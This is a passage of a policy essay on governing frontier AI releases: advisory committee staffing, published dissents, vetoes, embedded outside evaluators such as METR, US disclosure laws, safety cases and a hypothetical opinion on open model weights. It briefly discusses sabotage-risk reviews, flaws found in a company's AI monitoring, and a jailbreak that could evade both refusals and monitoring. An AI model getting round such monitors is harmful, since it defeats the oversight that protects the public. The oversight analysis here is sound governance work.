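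The officials who served the BSE working party and the American biosecurity board came from departments with an interest in the answer. Britain's *Code of Practice for Scientific Advisory Committees*, issued in 2001 and since revised, did not end such arrangements, and many committees still rely on staff from the department they advise. Under the code, these officials should guard against bias in the papers, meetings and minutes, but outsiders can rarely check whether they do, since the minutes don't show, for example, which witnesses the staff decided not to invite.

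A stronger arrangement would let the chair hire the staff, with a budget that executives cannot cut during a review. The staff would be able to demand raw test records and call their own witnesses. At least one of them should be able to rerun a test, because someone who can only summarise the developer's report will repeat its omissions.

However, the developer's staff know far more about where the problems are. An outsider may not realise that a log exists, or that a test that looks sound has failed before. Independent staff also cost money and need time to learn, and a company that releases models every few weeks will resent the wait. A mixed team avoids many of these problems. The developer's staff supply the facts, while the secretariat writes the questions and drafts the advice. The minutes could also record who proposed each paper and witness, which would take almost no effort.

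### Publishing the advice and the dissents

Under the British code, committees should publish their work and report disagreements that members cannot resolve. These practices are easiest for governments to neglect in an emergency. The British government did not publish the membership or minutes of SAGE, the group advising it on COVID-19, until May 2020, after months of criticism.

Members may speak less freely if they expect to see their doubts in a newspaper. Publication can also be dangerous. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) points out that some evidence about its models could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive.

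An outside reader can check what a company leaves out for these reasons. METR (2026) read the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, and assessed the scope of the redactions and whether it agreed with the stated reasons for them. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers had a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions and five passages missing from the public version. They tried to mark each conclusion that drew on non-public evidence, so that readers would know where they had to trust METR.

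The secrecy argument is weaker for the advice than for the evidence behind it. OpenAI already records its safety group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the recommendation, within limits for highly sensitive material. A company that can summarize the advice for its staff can probably publish a version of that summary. The recommendation, the vote and the reasons for any dissent would fit on a page and need not reveal how to make a weapon. If members fear for their grants or jobs, the body can publish their dissents anonymously.

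### A veto, or advice only

OpenAI's leaders are allowed to decide without the safety group, so they can bypass it when its advice would be most inconvenient, as Microsoft bypassed the joint safety board in India. Giving the group a veto would prevent this.

People blame a body with a veto for the disasters it allows but seldom notice the benefits it prevents, so its members have a reason to refuse too often. Executives would also have a stronger motive to control appointments to it. And experts, rather than directors or ministers, would decide how much risk the public should bear.

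Advisers without a veto need protection too. In 2009 the British home secretary dismissed David Nutt, who chaired the government's advisory council on drugs, after he publicly argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than several illegal drugs. The government then adopted principles that protect advisers' academic freedom. Under them, ministers should explain publicly why they reject important advice.

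A company or government could let advisers delay a release without letting them forbid it. If they object, the chief executive would have to wait 14 days, answer in writing and take the decision to the board. A mistaken objection would delay the release by two weeks. A full veto is easiest to justify for publishing weights, because the board cannot reverse that decision later. Limiting the veto to weights would give advisers less power to obstruct ordinary products, which the company can change or withdraw.

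### Evaluators inside the company

In autumn 2026, Anthropic gave METR, an outside evaluator, unusually deep access. Six METR employees received company equipment, office space and tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They could publish without prior approval, and Anthropic could remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR could tell the public what kind of material Anthropic had removed and whether the removal was justified.

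UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluator, with METR alone in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without approval. Those in the bottom tier, including SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. An announcement that "independent evaluators" examined a model could therefore refer to very different arrangements.

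An earlier pilot at OpenAI was more restrictive. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, each sent one researcher for three weeks, and company staff accompanied them on site. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what it had removed.

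Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for this kind of access. Tests on a finished model could not have caught the July attack on Hugging Face, which happened before the model was finished. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which outsiders cannot judge from the model alone. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it wants to do the work, but the incidents of 2026 support the argument.

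Even so, six people can examine only a small part of a large company. Jacob Krell of the consultancy Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". If each evaluator read 50 test runs a day, the team would need 470 working days to read the 141,000 that Anthropic searched for break-ins. Evaluators therefore have to sample the records or search them by computer, and they should publish how much they covered. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman, now head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

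People who work beside a company's staff may also come to share the staff's views. Anthropic compares its programme to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. After the financial crisis, the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor, to review its supervision, and in 2009 he found that examiners had become too deferential to the banks. Fixed terms and rotation reduce this danger, but they also mean losing people who have just learned where to look for problems.

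An evaluator's independence also depends on money. METR announced in August that it had secured commitments of about $71 million in six months. An evaluator with its own funds can more easily refuse bad terms, but readers also need to know whether its donors have an interest in AI companies. The same page reports two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key for using public models and later probed METR's infrastructure. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Companies therefore have reason to worry about leaks, but they can address many of these worries by restricting equipment, without restricting what evaluators may conclude.

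### The laws and the dispute over mandatory review

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027 and give developers 72 hours to report an incident. Neither law requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

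Disclosure laws can still change what a company examines. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it complies with California's law and the EU's code of practice. The framework covers incidents that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The older *Preparedness Framework* sets its threshold at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so a large range of disasters would count only under the new framework.

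There is no federal equivalent. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025 would have barred developers from deploying advanced models unless they took part in an Energy Department testing programme. Federal legislation had largely stalled by 30 November, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027, with Democrats in control of both chambers. Sponsors will have to reintroduce them, and President Trump, who has dismissed calls for regulation, could veto any that pass. Until a federal law is enacted, companies are bound only by state laws and their voluntary promises in the White House accord of September.

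Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, has asked for much more. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for binding rules. He wanted the release of unsafe models "blocked or reversed", according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November he set out what he called an early outline of legislation, but nobody had turned it into a bill by early December.

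Under the proposal described in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), developers at or near the frontier would have to assess risks when they begin training a model, begin using it internally and release it. A government agency or a licensed third party would test models and audit the companies. Officials could follow a clear procedure to block a release, a training run or internal use. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one, and the agency could extend that wait. Deutscher (2026) adds in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that auditors would stage mock cyberattacks to find out whether thieves could steal the weights.

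The main argument for mandatory review is that a careful company loses ground if its rivals can carry on. Amodei wrote that only a law could ensure widespread compliance (quoted in UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees on both points, though he considers even Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

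Protecting certified developers from lawsuits could make private verifiers less honest, because developers will pay more for a certificate that is easy to get if it also protects them in court. SB 813, a Californian bill introduced in 2025, would have licensed private verifiers and given the developers they certified some of this protection, but it stalled that year.

Opponents fear delay because 90 days could erase most of a frontier company's lead. A rule that binds every American developer need not change which of them leads, but their users would wait longer for new models, and foreign developers would not be bound by it. Amodei replies that the United States leads by enough to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China, such as export controls. His answer depends on the size of the lead and how well the controls work, and both could change within a year.

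Others fear that large companies will write the rules to suit themselves. Pankit Desai, who runs the security company Sequretek, said in Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* that American developers face cheaper Chinese models and want to protect themselves with "barriers which they will define". Limiting the law to frontier developers would spare most small companies, but not a newcomer about to reach the frontier. Anthropic already does some of what it wants the law to require, so complying would cost it less than it would cost a rival starting from nothing.

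There is good evidence that assigning auditors reduces one kind of capture. In 2013 the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues reported an experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Normally each factory chose and paid its own pollution auditor. For some factories, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The experiment tested these changes together, so it doesn't show how much assignment alone would achieve. Rechecking would also be harder for AI, because a model's intentions are harder to measure than smoke.

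Desai also doubts that reviewers could review models effectively, because officials cannot block models above a threshold until somebody can measure whether a model has crossed it. Amodei concedes that those measures are still in development. The American testing centre's small budget would not pay for many attempts to develop them. Mandatory review by a body that cannot find the danger would be worse than none if people trusted the result. A law could begin with duties that reviewers can already check, such as reporting incidents and protecting model weights. It could then require approval of models for a particular hazard only once a test for that hazard has worked on models known to be dangerous. For hazards that may never have such a test, officials would have to judge the developer's argument that the model is safe.

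### Safety cases and conditional approval

Britain has required offshore oil companies to make such arguments since the early 1990s, after a 1988 fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. An operator writes a safety case, which divides the claim that the platform is safe into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. A regulator then looks for the weakest claim.

OpenAI's framework lists three claims that could support such a case about misuse: users cannot get the model to help, monitoring will catch those who do, and the people with access are trustworthy. Suppose vetting admits 5% of attackers, refusals fail to stop 10%, and monitoring misses 10%. If the three safeguards fail independently, one attacker in 2,000 succeeds. If the trick that defeats the refusals also evades monitoring, one in 200 does. Publishing the weights removes all three safeguards, so the developer then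 has to argue that the model lacks the ability or adds little to what attackers already have.

People who already believe a system is safe tend to write poor safety cases. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that the people who wrote it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had left about 40% of the hazards unresolved. A reviewer of an AI safety case should therefore ask the developer for the strongest argument that the model is unsafe, and have someone with no stake in the release write one too.

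Since 1992 the FDA has granted accelerated approval to some drugs for serious diseases before the evidence that they help patients is complete. It relies on a proxy, such as shrinking tumours, and requires the company to then test whether patients benefit. An AI developer could similarly release a model to a limited group on the basis of proxy tests and study what people do with it.

The promised evidence often fails to show a benefit or arrives late. Ian Liu and colleagues reported in 2024 that, of 46 accelerated approvals for cancer drugs with more than five years of follow-up, only 43% had shown a clinical benefit in a confirmatory trial. Withdrawal can be slow even after a drug clearly fails its trial. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011. Its confirmatory trial failed in 2019, but it stayed on the market until 2023. In 2022 Congress allowed the agency to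 require that the confirmatory trial be under way before approval.

European regulators grant a conditional approval for one year at a time, so the company has to justify each renewal. This suits hosted AI models well, but it can't be applied to published weights because nobody can set an expiry date on them. Businesses build products on a new model within weeks and will oppose its withdrawal, so it helps if access ends on a known date unless somebody makes the case for extending it.

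### What an opinion should contain

An opinion should let someone who was not at the meeting act on it and recognise when it is out of date. It should identify the exact version and safeguards that the testers examined, how long they had and what stopped them from doing more. It should also list the hazards nobody tested, with the reason for each. The right response depends on whether testing was unlawful, there was no time for it or the developer refused access, and only the first of these is beyond the developer's control.

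Members should give their probabilities privately before they discuss them, and the opinion should report the median and the range. The opinion should recommend the most reversible option that provides most of the benefit. Every condition needs a named person to check it, since nobody can tell when a promise to "monitor closely" has been broken, and it therefore gives no warning.

The opinion also needs a review date and a list of findings that would reverse it. OpenAI promises something similar in its governance framework. When it accepts a risk, it will document its reasons and the foreseeable conditions under which they may no longer hold. It will decide every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models, and will update it sooner if something seriously undermines the reasoning.

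However, OpenAI can skip the six-monthly update if the model's abilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer. A model can become more dangerous without changing, because attackers learn new methods. Evidence about a hazard can also change while the product stays the same, as it did for British beef when scientists found BSE in a cat. A review should therefore consider what people have learned about the hazard, even if the developer has not changed the model.

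Reversal works best if the findings that would trigger it are specific and apply in both directions. "An outside team gets past the filters in under 40 hours" is a better trigger than "significant new evidence", because the two sides could disagree about whether evidence is significant. The opinion should also require the decision-maker to reconvene the same advisers, which the FDA often failed to do. METR set a useful example in its sabotage review by promising to publish an updated version if later changes to Anthropic's report materially affected its opinion.

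### A hypothetical opinion on open weights

In an invented case, a developer wants to publish the weights of Model H, which matches specialists on written biology tests. In a trial of harmless laboratory tasks, 4 of 30 novices succeeded with the model and 3 of 30 with only the internet. The ratio is 1.3, but its 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 5.5, so the model could have cut the success rate by two-thirds or multiplied it by five. Before testing began, the board decided to publish weights only if the chance that a model at least triples novices' success was below 1%. Seven advisers privately put that chance at 3, 5, 8, 10, 10, 15 and 30%.

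> **Opinion on Model H (hypothetical), 1 March 2027**
>
> The committee does not know whether Model H would help a novice make a biological weapon. It advises the board not to publish the weights now, and to offer the model as a hosted service with biology filters. Version 4 was tested without filters on written questions and in a trial of 60 novices, and a team spent three weeks retraining it for misuse. The tests did not cover work with dangerous agents, which would be unlawful; help for trained biologists, for lack of time; or retraining methods that do not yet exist. Members put the probability that the model at least triples novices' success at 3% to 30%, with a median of 10%, so no member's estimate meets the board's limit of 1%. Hosted access requires the head of security to confirm each month that the weights are secure, an outside team to attack the filters before launch, and the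 developer to run a trial with 172 novices. Access ends on the review date, 30 June 2027, unless the board renews it. Reasons to restrict it sooner are theft of the weights, a method that reliably defeats the filters, or a significant increase in success in the new trial. Reasons to reconsider publication are no significant increase in that trial, or another developer's release of weights that perform as well after the same retraining. One member dissents and would limit hosted access to vetted laboratories until the trial ends.

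The committee chose 172 novices because of the board's limit. Suppose, for simplicity, that the model either triples the success rate from 10% to 30% or has no effect. A trial with 62 people in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. If it found no effect, the median adviser's probability that the model triples the rate would fall from 10% to 2.2%. The developer would have paid for the trial and waited months for a result that could not persuade that adviser to publish. With 86 people in each group, the chance of detection would be 91%, and finding no effect would lower the adviser's probability to just under 1%.

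The larger trial would not persuade the adviser who began at 30%, who would still be at 3.7%, so the board should decide beforehand whether its limit applies to the median or to every member. The trial also covers only novices. A trained biologist might get much more from Model H, but the board wrote its rule with novices in mind, so the rule would still allow publication. The committee should point this out in March, while the board can still change the rule without knowing the trial's result.
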